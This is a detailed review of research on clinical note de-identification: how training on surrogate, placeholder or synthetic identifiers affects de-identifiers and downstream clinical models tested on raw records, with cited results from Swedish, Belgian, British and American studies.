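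Real collections usually overlap slightly, which can make the estimate look more trustworthy than it is. *Mandoline* (2021) describes how a classifier-based method can put very high weights on the few source examples that resemble the target, so the estimate depends on a handful of cases. In a collection with placeholders, the notes that most resemble raw ones may be the ones where the de-identifier missed a name. If those names are also missing from the answer key, reweighting would magnify the error.

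Putting placeholders into the raw notes as well would make the two collections overlap, but the estimate would then apply to sanitized rather than raw input. Reweighting the training data isn't an easy solution either. In the image experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the weights affected a neural network's predictions early in training but had little effect after several hundred passes through the data.

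### From different text to different behaviour

A detectable difference may leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy falls only if more of the inputs are of kinds the model gets wrong. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives four examples from tabular data, including hospital readmissions and bank marketing. MMD and several other detectors identified the shift with an AUC of at least 0.9, although accuracy fell by no more than the study's threshold of about five percentage points.

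The same change in text can also affect one task and not another. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), models trained on rephrased notes did about as well on three prediction tasks as models trained on the originals. On a fourth, assigning detailed diagnosis codes from about 8,000 options, F1 fell by 4–10%. Rephrasing the notes in smaller chunks recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the rephrasing model had been dropping details from long notes.

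Conversely, a difference too small to affect an average can be serious. If a de-identifier deletes the name of a disease from 20 notes out of 10,000, the word frequencies hardly change, but a model may give those 20 patients the wrong advice. Simple counts can sometimes reveal more than a distance. Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, found that about 15% of the real notes with identifiers repeated one, but none of the synthetic notes did. The synthetic notes were also shorter, with a median of 36 words compared with 57 for the real notes. As he replaced more of the real training notes with synthetic ones, the de-identifier missed at least one identifier in more documents.

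The model's own output also provides clues, but they aren't always reliable. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), confidence can stop tracking accuracy under distribution shift, and models can agree more even when they are consistently wrong. Two de-identifiers trained on the same faulty notes might agree that "Ruthie" is an ordinary word. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a method called Detectron, which trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on the new inputs and flags the shift as harmful if they disagree much more than they would on familiar data.

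A developer who has both the raw and sanitized versions of each record can use a simpler method that requires no labels, comparing the model's answers on the two versions. If the answers match for 98% of the records, accuracy on the two versions can differ by at most two percentage points, provided that sanitizing hasn't changed the right answers. This limit doesn't apply to finding names, where sanitizing does change the right answer. Even where the limit applies, the other 2% could include dangerous mistakes.

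If the hospital can label even a few raw notes, Rabanser and colleagues suggest choosing those that the classifier most confidently tags as coming from the new data. If the model performs poorly on them, that is a warning that the shift is harmful. These notes are extreme cases, so estimating the error rate for the whole collection requires a random sample. If the model is correct on 90 of 100 random notes, the 90% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 85% to 95%.

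## Training a de-identifier without real identifiers

A de-identifier has to find the details that sanitizing removes from its training data, and each one it misses can expose a patient. Training on real identifiers keeps those details in the data, but the resulting model may be too sensitive to release. Hellemans and colleagues, who built the Belgian software MedDeID, published the model they trained on synthetic notes but could not share the one they trained on hospital records.

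### Surrogates in Swedish records

Berg, Chomutare and Dalianis (2019), in *Building a De-identification System for Real Swedish Clinical Text*, wanted a de-identifier that one hospital could give to another without revealing its patients' identities. They had records from Karolinska University Hospital in which annotators had marked the identifiers by hand, and a second version in which a program had replaced every identifier with a surrogate. They trained a statistical model on each version. Both models were conditional random fields (CRFs), which label words using clues such as spelling, grammar and lists of known names. The table shows their recall.

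| Identifier | Trained and tested on real identifiers | Trained on surrogates, tested on real identifiers | Trained and tested on surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 92.4% | 72.4% | 98.1% |
| Last name | 93.2% | 38.9% | 97.6% |
| Full date | 95.5% | 22.0% | 86.3% |
| Partial date | 94.9% | 94.8% | 96.1% |
| Telephone number | 83.0% | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| Location | 58.5% | 53.9% | 74.1% |
| Care unit | 64.0% | 16.3% | 87.5% |
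| Age | 68.8% | 81.3% | 68.1% |
| All | 85.3% | 49.8% | 92.2% |

Training on surrogates more than tripled the share of real identifiers that the model missed. For last names, that share rose from 7% to 61%, although the surrogate-trained model found 97.6% of surrogate last names. The model trained on real identifiers did worse on surrogates than on real identifiers, as in the Vanderbilt experiment.

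Berg and colleagues traced much of the loss to the choice of surrogates. Only 20% of the identifiers in the surrogate version were unique, compared with 78% in the real one. For last names, the figures were 15% and 86%, or about 140 different names versus 820. A model trained on the same few surnames repeatedly can score well by memorizing them. That would explain why the CRF missed so many unfamiliar last names but was right 97% of the time when it flagged one.

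The surrogate dates had four-digit years, while the real notes used two digits. The surrogate care units were often too general for an annotator to have marked them in a real note, and they included no infirmaries, which appear often in the real notes. Many of the surrogate locations were misleading training examples because they were tiny rural places with names ending in "-gården", an ending that was common among care units in the real notes.

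Some of these misses would not expose anyone. The scoring required the exact words and the right type, so a place labelled as a care unit counted as a miss, even though a hospital that deletes everything flagged would still remove it. Finding two dates but not the dash between them could also count as a miss. But mislabelling probably explains little of the loss on last names, because 97% of the words the model labelled as first names were first names.

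Berg and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence. Its recall on real identifiers fell from 78.6% to 55.1% when surrogates replaced the real identifiers in its training data. The surrogates may account for only part of this drop, because the two versions also used different word embeddings. The version trained on real identifiers used embeddings learned from 200 million tokens of clinical text. The version trained on surrogates used embeddings learned from 21 million tokens of a Swedish medical journal, which the researchers chose because it contains no patient data. The surrogate-trained LSTM still found 75.0% of real last names, almost twice the CRF's share, so the harm from a narrow set of surrogates also depends on the model.

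### Pretraining on placeholders

Placeholders can affect a de-identifier indirectly, through the language model it is built on. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) took BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, and trained it further on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, in which placeholders replace the identifiers. They then fine-tuned the resulting model, ClinicalBERT, on five tasks.

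The extra pretraining helped on the three tasks that did not involve identifiers. For example, accuracy at judging whether one clinical statement follows from another rose from 77.6% to 80.8%. On the two de-identification tasks, F1 fell from 93.9 to 91.5 on one and from 92.8 to 92.6 on the other. When the researchers repeated the experiment starting from BioBERT, a version of BERT with further training on biomedical articles, the extra pretraining again did not improve de-identification.

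Their explanation is that the model learned during pretraining to predict placeholders in positions where the de-identification tasks had realistic surrogates. It would have been trained on "Mrs [NAME] slipped on ice" many times but never on "Mrs Parkinson slipped on ice".

The loss was probably small because fine-tuning used labelled notes that also contained surrogates, which gave the model another chance to learn what names look like. Alsentzer and colleagues suggested putting surrogates into the notes before pretraining, but they did not test this. They also had no real identifiers to test on, so the loss on raw notes could be larger or smaller than these scores suggest.

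### From one hospital to another

The surrogates in the i2b2 notes are less repetitive than the Swedish ones and were designed to fit the context. Even so, the de-identifier that Lee and colleagues trained on these and similar notes had an F1 about 13 points lower than a locally trained one when both were tested on the University of Washington's authentic identifiers.

Scores varied widely around that average, depending on the kind of note. A model trained on the 2014 i2b2 collection had an F1 of 94.3 on surgery notes but only 71.0 on psychiatry notes, where it found 58.3% of the identifiers. Dates made up 92% of the identifiers in the surgery notes, and Lee and colleagues found that dates transfer most easily because clinicians write them in only a few ways. In the psychiatry notes, almost a quarter of the identifiers were patients' names.

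Variety in the training notes helped. A model trained on the 2014 collection, which mixes several kinds of note, scored an F1 of 82.3 on psychiatric intake notes from the same hospital group. A model trained only on discharge summaries scored 58.2 on the same test. Both training collections and the test set contained surrogates, so the 24-point difference did not come from a switch to real names.

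British results look more encouraging. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested several systems on 3,650 British radiology and pathology records with real identifiers. A language model trained on i2b2 notes, which are American and contain surrogate identifiers, found 97.9% of names, 97.2% of dates, 99.4% of telephone numbers and 92.4% of medical record numbers.

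However, 99.6% of the names in those records belonged to health professionals, and only 31 belonged to patients. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors' names transfer well because they come with clues that hospitals use consistently, such as "Dr." and "signed by". A patient's nickname or the name of a patient's daughter has no such clue, so the British result is weak evidence about the names that matter most, those of patients and their families.

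### Training only on synthetic notes

By 2026, researchers could have a language model write thousands of training notes about no real patient. Hellemans and colleagues took clinical scenarios from Synthea, a program that simulates patients, and added invented identifiers drawn from Belgian lists. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini turned each case into a Dutch note with markers around the identifiers. Their software then deleted the markers and recorded their positions, so nobody had to label the training notes by hand.

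The researchers prioritized making the notes difficult over making them realistic. The notes vary in layout and contain many things that resemble identifiers, such as laboratory results, device numbers and diseases named after people. The researchers trained one model on 6,493 of these notes and another with the same architecture on 4,470 real notes from Antwerp University Hospital. In the table, recall is the share of identifying characters that the model detected, and over-redaction is the share of all other text that it wrongly removed.

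| Test notes | Recall, hospital-trained | Recall, synthetic-trained | Over-redaction, hospital-trained | Over-redaction, synthetic-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 real hospital notes | 98.9% | 96.1% | 0.24% | 0.83% |
| 100 real general-practice notes | 87.0% | 90.3% | 0.29% | 1.22% |
| 300 synthetic notes | 96.6% | 99.8% | 0.39% | 0.28% |

The synthetic-trained model looked almost perfect on the synthetic test, but its test gap was 3.7 percentage points for the hospital notes and 9.5 for the general-practice notes. Still, although it was trained without real names, it did far better on real notes than the Swedish CRF, and better than every outside system in the comparison.

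In the hospital, the model trained on real notes had recall 2.8 points higher than the model trained on synthetic notes. In general practice, the synthetic-trained model led by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.2). Hellemans and colleagues argue that a model trained on one hospital's notes learns that hospital's habits along with the task, and that it would learn fewer such habits from deliberately varied synthetic notes. Real training data from one site can therefore transfer worse than varied synthetic data.

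The synthetic-trained model's 3.3-point lead in general practice may come partly from flagging more text. It wrongly removed about four times as much text there as the other model, and a model that flags more will usually find more identifiers. The researchers did not compare the two models at equal levels of over-redaction. The synthetic-trained model also had 45% more training notes, and the result comes from a single practice, where one physician marked the identifiers.

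Counting characters also makes both models look better than they are, because a long address counts for more than a short name. When each identifier is counted once, the hospital-trained model detected 3,102 of the 4,008 identifiers in the general-practice notes (77.4%), and the synthetic-trained model detected 3,218 (80.3%). In the hospital notes, the hospital-trained model detected 98.2% and the synthetic-trained model 92.8%. The true rates may be a little higher, because the count matched each detection to only one identifier, even when the detection covered two.

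Performance also varied by type of identifier. On hospital notes, the synthetic-trained model found 98.2% of the characters in patients' names but only 77.0% of those in the names of healthcare organizations, where the hospital-trained model found 94.7%. Care units were also the weakest category for the Swedish CRF. A generator that uses general lists is unlikely to produce the names staff use for their own wards.

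*Large Language Model Empowered Privacy-Protected Framework for PHI Annotation in Clinical Notes* (2025) also found weaker results outside the synthetic test. It compared models fine-tuned on synthetic notes with general-purpose language models. The fine-tuned models did better on 1,000 synthetic notes, but the two groups performed about equally on 100 real ones.

*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) reports that a model trained on 821 synthetic German documents found 84.4% of the sensitive characters in GraSCCo, the Graz Synthetic Clinical text Corpus. The study treats this human-written corpus as real data, although its name describes it as synthetic. The 84.4% therefore measures transfer from machine-written to human-written text, and recall on authentic patient notes could differ.

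### Changing one detail at a time

To find out what the two Dutch models had learned to rely on, Hellemans and colleagues altered one feature at a time in 100 notes from each of their three test sets. They changed the names themselves, their capitalization and form, the format and year of dates, and how ages were written. They then measured how many of the altered identifiers each model still found and labelled correctly.

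Swapping one set of names for another made no significant difference to either model, though a narrow stock of Swedish surrogates might have made the models vulnerable to this change. Rewriting dates in another format lowered recall by at most one point for either model.

Changing the form of patients' names in the synthetic notes, for instance by reducing a full name to initials, had a larger effect. The hospital-trained model lost 19.2 points. The synthetic-trained model's largest loss in any test was 4.6 points, when the capitalization of caregivers' names changed in the general-practice notes. Across all the tests, counting gains as zero, the hospital-trained model lost an average of 2.96 points and the synthetic-trained model lost 1.25.

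Initials caused the largest drop for the hospital-trained model, while the synthetic-trained model had more trouble with a first name standing alone. "Ring Ruthie" might therefore be harder for the synthetic-trained model, although that model did better on average.

Moving dates to other years lowered recall for both models on real notes, by 4.0 to 7.8 points. Dates in new records move forward every year, so a de-identifier that worked well on its training notes could get worse even if staff keep writing the same way. These experiments were fairly small, some with as few as 19 notes, so they are a better guide to which changes hurt performance than to how much.

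### Tests with invented identifiers

A good score on one set of invented identifiers may not hold even on another. One example is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI describes as a model for detecting and redacting personal information in text. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, the company trained it on a mix of publicly available and synthetic data. OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% and a recall of 98% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark.

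Hellemans and colleagues ran the same model on two other synthetic English collections. It detected 96.3% of identifying characters in clinical notes generated from templates and 63.5% in short search queries of the kind a clinician might type. On real Dutch notes, it detected 72.1% in the hospital and 66.9% in general practice, where it also removed 11.46% of the text it should have kept. The interval around that last figure is 3% to 20%, so a few notes may account for much of the wrongly removed text.

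Privacy Filter did poorly partly because it has no category for professions or healthcare organizations, which the test counted as identifiers. It found none of the professions and 12.6% of the healthcare organizations. The researchers also used the model as released, without adapting it to Dutch medical text. OpenAI says fine-tuning on a small amount of specialized data raised F1 from 54% to 96% in its own test, so a hospital that adapts the model should expect better results than these.

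Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, built a harder test from 200 documents, including tax forms, police reports, emails and server logs. They divided identifiers into mandatory ones, which a program should always hide, and contextual ones, which may or may not be sensitive depending on who will read the document. Their measure, the R-Score, is:

R-Score = mandatory identifiers covered / (all mandatory identifiers + penalties for wrong removals + penalties for partly covered contextual identifiers)

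If all eight identifiers in the fictional note about Mrs Parkinson are mandatory, the de-identifier's R-Score is 7 / (8 + 2) = 0.70, because it covered seven and made two wrong removals. Its F1 was 0.82. The R-Score is stricter because each error adds a full point to the denominator.

Privacy Filter averaged an R-Score of 0.58, compared with 0.71 for large general-purpose models that edited the documents through file-editing tools. The stricter formula explains only a little of the difference from OpenAI's own figure, since an F1 of 0.96 would correspond to an R-Score of about 0.92 in a simple case like the fictional note. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the documents, which are longer and messier than those in most benchmarks, and from different views of what a program should hide.

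On a subset of 48 documents, the majority decisions of human volunteers scored 0.77, compared with 0.64 for Privacy Filter and 0.81 for GPT-5.4, the best model tested, though newer models have since come out. The volunteers hid 89.4% of mandatory identifiers but only 47.7% of contextual ones, and they often disagreed about the contextual ones. Any recall figure therefore depends on someone's decision about what counts as an identifier.

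RedactionBench is not a test on raw input. Of its 200 documents, 99 are synthetic, and language models invented many of the identifiers in the others. While creating them, Brynjólfsson and colleagues kept noticing the same giveaway patterns, which they had also seen in other benchmarks:

- names that turn up far too often, such as Priya and Okafor
- telephone numbers containing 555
- passwords and keys containing "abc123" or an alphabetical run of letters
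- account numbers whose digits simply count up or down
- log entries that all fall exactly on the hour

The surrogate version of the fictional note contains the name Priya and a 555 telephone number. A de-identifier trained on thousands of such notes could learn that telephone numbers contain 555. Brynjólfsson and colleagues corrected these patterns in their own documents, but they have not formally measured how realistic the results are.

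### Vary the training data, then count misses on real notes

Surrogates and synthetic notes should, first of all, be varied. They need a long list of local names with little repetition, in all the forms that staff use, including initials, nicknames and first names alone. They also need dates from past and future years, the hospital's own names for its wards, and plenty of terms that resemble identifiers but that the model must learn to leave alone, such as Parkinson's disease. Searching the finished text for repeated values and giveaway patterns takes little effort and requires no patient data.

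Simple rules can cover some of what the training data lack. Berg and colleagues recommend them for rigid formats such as dates. MedDeID can also search a note for the patient and caregiver names stored with it. This search raised Privacy Filter's recall on the hospital notes from 66.2% to 72.1%. The hospital-trained model gained only 0.1 points because it already found nearly all of those names. A stored list would not help with "Ruthie" unless someone had recorded the nickname.

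A small number of labelled local notes can help more. Lee and colleagues estimate that a hospital needs about 300 labelled notes to reach an F1 of 90 from scratch, but only 50 to 150 if it starts with a model trained on other hospitals' surrogate notes. In the British study, a commercial de-identifier called AnonCAT at first found only 23.6% of telephone numbers because it did not recognize the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. After Kuo and colleagues adapted it with 365 local examples, it found 98.7%.

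But the same adaptation lowered AnonCAT's recall for names from 98.1% to 78.5%. Lee and colleagues' results show a similar drop. Pretraining on the other hospitals' notes raised overall F1 at the University of Washington from 91.1 to 91.7, and F1 for patients' names from 86.6 to 87.0, but recall for patients' names fell from 87.1% to 83.4%. The model with the higher F1 would have left more patients' names in the text, so recall needs checking separately for each type of identifier after every change to the model.

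The final check has to use real notes, inside the hospital if necessary, and enough of them to contain the identifiers that matter most. If a de-identifier misses none of 31 patients' names, the number in the British records, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. With 337 names, the number in the Antwerp hospital test, that upper limit falls to 0.9%. Both limits again assume that errors are independent.

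The hospital should also count how many notes contain at least one miss. The Belgian general-practice notes had about 40 identifiers each, so a de-identifier with 99% recall would miss at least one identifier in about a third of the notes, if its errors were independent. Someone should also read the misses, because a missed year and a missed surname do not carry the same risk.

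## Training clinical models on sanitized records

A model that extracts diagnoses from a note, or assigns codes to them, usually doesn't need to know who the patient is. Sanitizing its training data should therefore harm it much less than it would harm a de-identifier, and most experiments have found little or no average loss in performance. But many of these experiments also sanitized the test notes, so they could not detect a loss that appears only on raw input.

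Sanitizing leaves most of a note unchanged, which is one reason to expect small losses. *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2022) reports that identifiers made up an estimated 1.57% of the text in the Swedish hospital records it used. But almost 20% of the sentences in discharge summaries contained at least one identifier, so deleting those sentences removes far more text than replacing only the identifiers.

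### 300 Swedish models

Clinical language models are often pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled notes, then fine-tuned on labelled ones. Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues found no harm on six tasks from pretraining on notes with surrogate identifiers, or on notes from which they had deleted every sentence with a detected identifier. *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification* (Vakili and Dalianis, 2022) found no significant loss on three tasks from fine-tuning on notes with surrogate identifiers. Vakili and colleagues, who review both studies, do not state whether the test notes were raw.

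Their own 2024 experiment combined the two stages. They started with two versions of BERT, each pretrained on about 2.8 billion words from Karolinska University Hospital. One had learned from raw notes and the other from notes with surrogates. For fine-tuning, the researchers prepared three versions of the labelled notes: the raw notes, and two sets with surrogates, for which they used a weaker and a stronger de-identifier. There were five tasks:

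- marking diagnoses, findings, body parts and drugs
- marking each diagnosis and rating how certain it was, on six levels from "certainly positive" to "certainly negative"
- rating certainty for a whole document
- assigning diagnosis codes, in ten groups, to discharge summaries about digestive diseases
- deciding whether a drug had caused the diagnosis

The researchers used all 30 combinations of two pretrained models, three versions of the notes and five tasks. For each combination, they divided the notes into ten parts, or folds. They then trained ten models, each tested on a different held-out fold, for a total of 300 models. The table shows the average F1.

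| Pretraining notes | Fine-tuning and test notes | Clinical terms | Certainty, by diagnosis | Certainty, by document | Diagnosis codes | Drug-caused diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.729 | 0.821 | 0.186 |
| Raw | Surrogates, weaker de-identifier | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.190 |
| Raw | Surrogates, stronger de-identifier | 0.841 | 0.668 | 0.726 | 0.814 | 0.188 |
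| Surrogates | Raw | 0.861 | 0.696 | 0.726 | 0.835 | 0.188 |
| Surrogates | Surrogates, weaker de-identifier | 0.856 | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.198 |
| Surrogates | Surrogates, stronger de-identifier | 0.853 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.832 | 0.205 |

The researchers compared the combinations with Mann-Whitney U tests, which check whether the ten scores from one combination tend to rank above the ten from another. Of 150 tests, 126 showed no significant difference at the 5% level. Six combinations give only 15 pairs per task, or 75 in all, so the researchers apparently tested each pair in both directions. If so, the 24 significant results mean that about a third of the pairs differed significantly.

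Few of those differences favored raw notes over surrogates. With the same pretrained model, fine-tuning on raw notes did significantly better than fine-tuning on surrogates in three comparisons. The largest difference was in rating the certainty of each diagnosis, where F1 was 0.686 with raw notes and 0.639 with surrogates from the weaker de-identifier. Raw notes did not significantly beat both surrogate versions on any task, and 150 tests could produce several false positives by chance. Models that used surrogates at both stages never did significantly worse than models that used raw notes at both. Vakili and colleagues concluded that a developer could use surrogates throughout training without harming performance.

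Their test doesn't show this for raw input, because they tested each model on the same kind of notes it had been fine-tuned on. Scores from matched tests like this can hide two large gaps that cancel out, as they did in the Vanderbilt experiment. Gaps that large are less likely when the answer isn't in the identifiers, but their test can't rule them out. The researchers had the raw version of every record, so they could have run the surrogate-trained models on the raw records without any new training or labels.

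The first and fourth rows of the table show the effect of pretraining, because they differ only in the pretraining notes and both use raw notes for fine-tuning and testing. The model pretrained on surrogates scored between 0.003 lower and 0.014 higher than the other. This is good evidence that pretraining on surrogates did no serious harm, but not that it helped, because the researchers compared only one pretrained model of each kind.

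The result may also not generalize for two other reasons. The scores for drug-caused diagnoses were so low that the task is a poor test of whether sanitizing would hurt a model that performed it well. The surrogates were also unusually varied, drawn from lists of 244,000 first names and 34,000 surnames, so a hospital that uses a short list of names might get worse results.

### When more uniform text helps

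*Closing the Gap* (Lange, Adel and Strötgen, 2020) tested all four combinations of original and sanitized text for training and testing. The model marked medical terms in Spanish clinical cases, and the de-identifier replaced each identifier with the name of its class. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Tested on original text | Tested on text with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original text | 89.7 | 89.6 |
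| Trained on text with placeholders | 89.6 | 90.0 |

The model trained and tested on placeholders did best. Lange, Adel and Strötgen suggest that de-identification makes the input more uniform. If every patient's name becomes the same placeholder, the model has fewer distinct words to process, and the placeholder still indicates that the text mentions a person.

On original text, the placeholder-trained model had no advantage. The training gap was 0.1 points, and the test gap was 0.4. A hospital would get the benefit only if it also ran a de-identifier on its live notes. Even then, the 0.3-point gain may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model three times and reported the best result. They call the original text "non-anonymized" but do not say whether its identifiers belonged to real patients.

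They also found that the de-identifier's mistakes had little effect on average F1. It rose only from 90.0 to 90.1 when they trained and tested the model on placeholders based on human labels instead of the de-identifier's output.

For a hospital that does sanitize live input, they propose training the de-identifier and the term-finding model together. The joint model hides each detected identifier before the term-finding part processes the text. It scored 90.0 in Spanish and 88.7 in English, compared with 89.6 and 88.0 for a separate de-identifier followed by a model trained on original text. The difference was statistically significant only in English. These tests used sanitized input, which is what the term-finding part would process in such a hospital.

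### Placeholders, surrogates and deleted sentences

A Swedish experiment from 2020, which Vakili and colleagues review, compared four ways of handling detected identifiers: surrogates, class names, a uniform "XXXX", and deletion of the whole sentence. The task was to find clinical terms in three collections of notes. Surrogates did the least harm. Class names and "XXXX" did slightly more harm, about equally, and deleting sentences did much more. The publication describes the sanitized notes as training data but does not state whether the test notes were raw.

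Deleting sentences that contain identifiers often removes clinical information too. In those notes, 67% of the sentences that gave a patient's age also named a disorder, so deleting "82-year-old man with Alzheimer's" to hide his age would also remove a training example of Alzheimer's. This loss probably matters less in pretraining, where billions of words remain, which would explain why Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues found no harm from deletion at that stage.

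The researchers also varied how readily the de-identifier flagged words. Its most balanced setting had a recall of 93% and a precision of 96%. A more cautious setting raised recall to 98% and lowered precision to 78%. This caused little further loss in finding clinical terms unless the researchers deleted whole sentences. At the most extreme setting, recall was 99.9% but precision was only 13%, and the de-identifier flagged about a third of all clinical terms. A hospital can therefore accept some false detections in exchange for privacy, but not as many as the extreme setting produces.

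Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2023), in *Clinical Text Anonymization, its Influence on Downstream NLP Tasks*, sanitized only the training notes, because a hospital would use the finished model on its own unaltered records. They tried seven sanitization methods on six English collections, for tasks such as classifying patients by smoking status and finding medications. But the documents had already been de-identified before the experiment, so the "original" test notes were sanitized too. The results therefore show the effect of masking identifiers in notes that no longer contained real ones.

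Masking the remaining identifiers with "XXXX" changed performance by between −1.2% and +1.6%. The only significant change was an improvement in judging whether one clinical statement follows from another. The researchers suggest that the model learned to rely on more relevant words. In an earlier version, *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (2022), they also considered random differences between training runs, which could explain the nonsignificant changes.

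Harsher sanitization methods lower performance more, but how much depends on whether the task needs the information they remove. Masking every number lowered performance on one medication task by 5.1%, because doses and strengths contain numbers, but had almost no effect on a smoking-status task. Merging the notes of four patients into one document lowered performance on identifying obesity and related conditions by 37%.

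Outside medicine, Lothritz, Lebichot and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Text De-Identification on Downstream NLP Tasks*, compared six ways of treating personal names on nine tasks, including detecting fake news and sorting bank customers' emails. They sanitized the test data in the same way as the training data, so their main comparison can't show how models perform when the two differ. They then tested the models trained on raw text with sanitized text, which is relevant to sanitizing live input, but they never tested a model trained on sanitized text with raw text.

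The recommendation to use random names rests on a ranking of methods that changed with the language model. With BERT, the best method overall gave each person one random name throughout a document, and the worst gave a new random name at every mention. With ERNIE, using a new name at every mention ranked first, and keeping one name per person ranked next to last.

Their results show more clearly that deleting names without replacing them can hurt performance. In a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this lowered BERT's score from 0.555 to 0.443, probably because "Paul is here" becomes "is here". In some tasks, models tested on sanitized input also did better with random names than with placeholders. When a BERT model trained on raw news stories was tested on detecting fake news in sanitized ones, its F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.963 with random names and to 0.907 with numbered placeholders.

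### Clinical words that look like identifiers

A de-identifier can remove information a clinical model needs, such as disease names that look like surnames. In the 2020 Swedish experiment, the de-identifier always treated "Sjögren" and "von Willebrand" as surnames, even when they named diseases. It did better with Parkinson's disease, which appeared 11 times in its training notes. Vakili and colleagues cite later work suggesting that BERT-based de-identifiers make this mistake less often.

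Names of drugs and hospital units also cause confusion. In that experiment, drugs overlapped more than any other type of clinical term with the words the program flagged. Averaged over all the settings, F1 fell by 3.9% for drugs and 1.4% for findings such as symptoms. Averaging across term types would have partly hidden the loss for drugs.

De-identification can distort a clinical record even when it detects identifiers correctly. For example, a surrogate generator that replaces one clinic's name with another might change "seen at the diabetes clinic" to "seen at the eye clinic", which would also change the apparent reason for the visit.

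Language models can also remove clinical information when they de-identify notes. Llama 3.3, which Aghakasiri and colleagues tested for this task, rewrites the whole note, so it can change words unrelated to identity. It removed some of these words even though the researchers instructed it to leave everything else untouched. Their examples of harmful changes include the loss of "stop" from "stop smoking". If no placeholder marks the gap, a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

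The damage each program did depends on how many wrong removals it made and what share of them changed clinical information, as estimated from the samples of 500 wrong removals. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the damage per document.

| Documents | De-identifier | Wrong removals | Share that changed clinical information | Estimated clinical changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
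| 204 referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 17.8% | 2.1 |
| 204 referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| 204 referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 2.8% | 4.1 |
| 2,000 discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 52.6% | 4.3 |
| 2,000 discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 50.4% | 12.6 |
| 2,000 discharge summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 88.8% | 13.9 |

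Llama had the worst share in the referral letters but probably did the least damage there. ClinicalBERT did the least damage in the discharge summaries, but its developers had pretrained it on notes from the same collection, which may have helped. Aghakasiri and colleagues did not train a clinical model on the results, so their study measures how much information was lost but not how many wrong diagnoses would follow. The notes contained surrogates, so the number of false detections could differ on raw notes.

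### Training on synthetic notes

A developer can also replace the notes with synthetic ones. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, extracted key phrases from MIMIC-III discharge summaries and had GPT-3.5 write a new patient description around each set of phrases. They trained a neural network on these descriptions to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes, then tested it on real discharge summaries. Those summaries were still sanitized, because MIMIC-III is de-identified.

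The model trained on 4,033 real notes scored 0.69 on micro-F1, which pools all the decisions, and 0.63 on macro-F1. The models trained on synthetic notes scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on micro-F1 and between 0.59 and 0.62 on macro-F1. Halving the number of real notes caused about the same loss, lowering micro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.69 and macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.63.

The test was easier for the synthetic notes than many clinical uses would be. GPT-3.5 worked from phrases in the real notes, which may have preserved many of the words that point to a diagnosis. The synthetic notes still gave little extra protection against an attacker trying to work out whose records had trained the model. The researchers also removed all numbers before extracting the phrases, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that depend on doses or laboratory results. It also used common codes, for which a model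 sees the most examples, whereas the 2026 experiment with rephrased notes found a drop in performance on a much longer list of detailed codes.

Most of these results come from small models that choose a label or mark a word, such as BERT, which has about 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). None of the experiments described here fine-tuned a large generative model on sanitized or synthetic notes and then tested it on raw ones, so the older results are weak evidence of how such a model would perform.

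A larger model might handle real names better because its general training data included so many. But unlike a classifier, it could also reproduce artifacts of sanitization in the text it writes. After fine-tuning on thousands of notes with placeholders, it might address a discharge letter to "[NAME]" or copy the surrogate generator's odd dates into a summary. An F1 score for diagnosis codes would not reveal either problem.

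### Rare errors behind a steady average

Average scores also cannot rule out dangerous errors in a small group of patients. If diseases named after doctors made up 1% of the diagnoses in a test, and training on sanitized notes made a model miss all of them, its overall recall would fall by at most one percentage point. In the Swedish diagnosis-code task, F1 had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points across folds, so a complete failure on these diseases could look like ordinary variation.

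Aghakasiri and colleagues found direct evidence that diagnosis codes can fail to show when de-identification damages a note's clinical content. They tested an existing measure that predicts codes from a note before and after de-identification and calculates how many stay the same. On 20 notes, they compared it with human judgements of how many sentences had kept their clinical meaning. The correlation was −0.34 for referral letters and 0.04 for discharge summaries, so the measure was almost useless for detecting lost meaning. Changes to a patient's history or test results can affect treatment without changing any code.

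They had more success asking a language model whether each short passage had lost clinical information. Its ratings correlated with the human judgements at 0.78 for referral letters and 0.40 for discharge summaries. It still raised many false alarms. When it checked Llama's changes to a set of discharge summaries, only 11% of the passages it flagged had lost clinical information. Such a check can help people decide what to read, but it can't replace human review.

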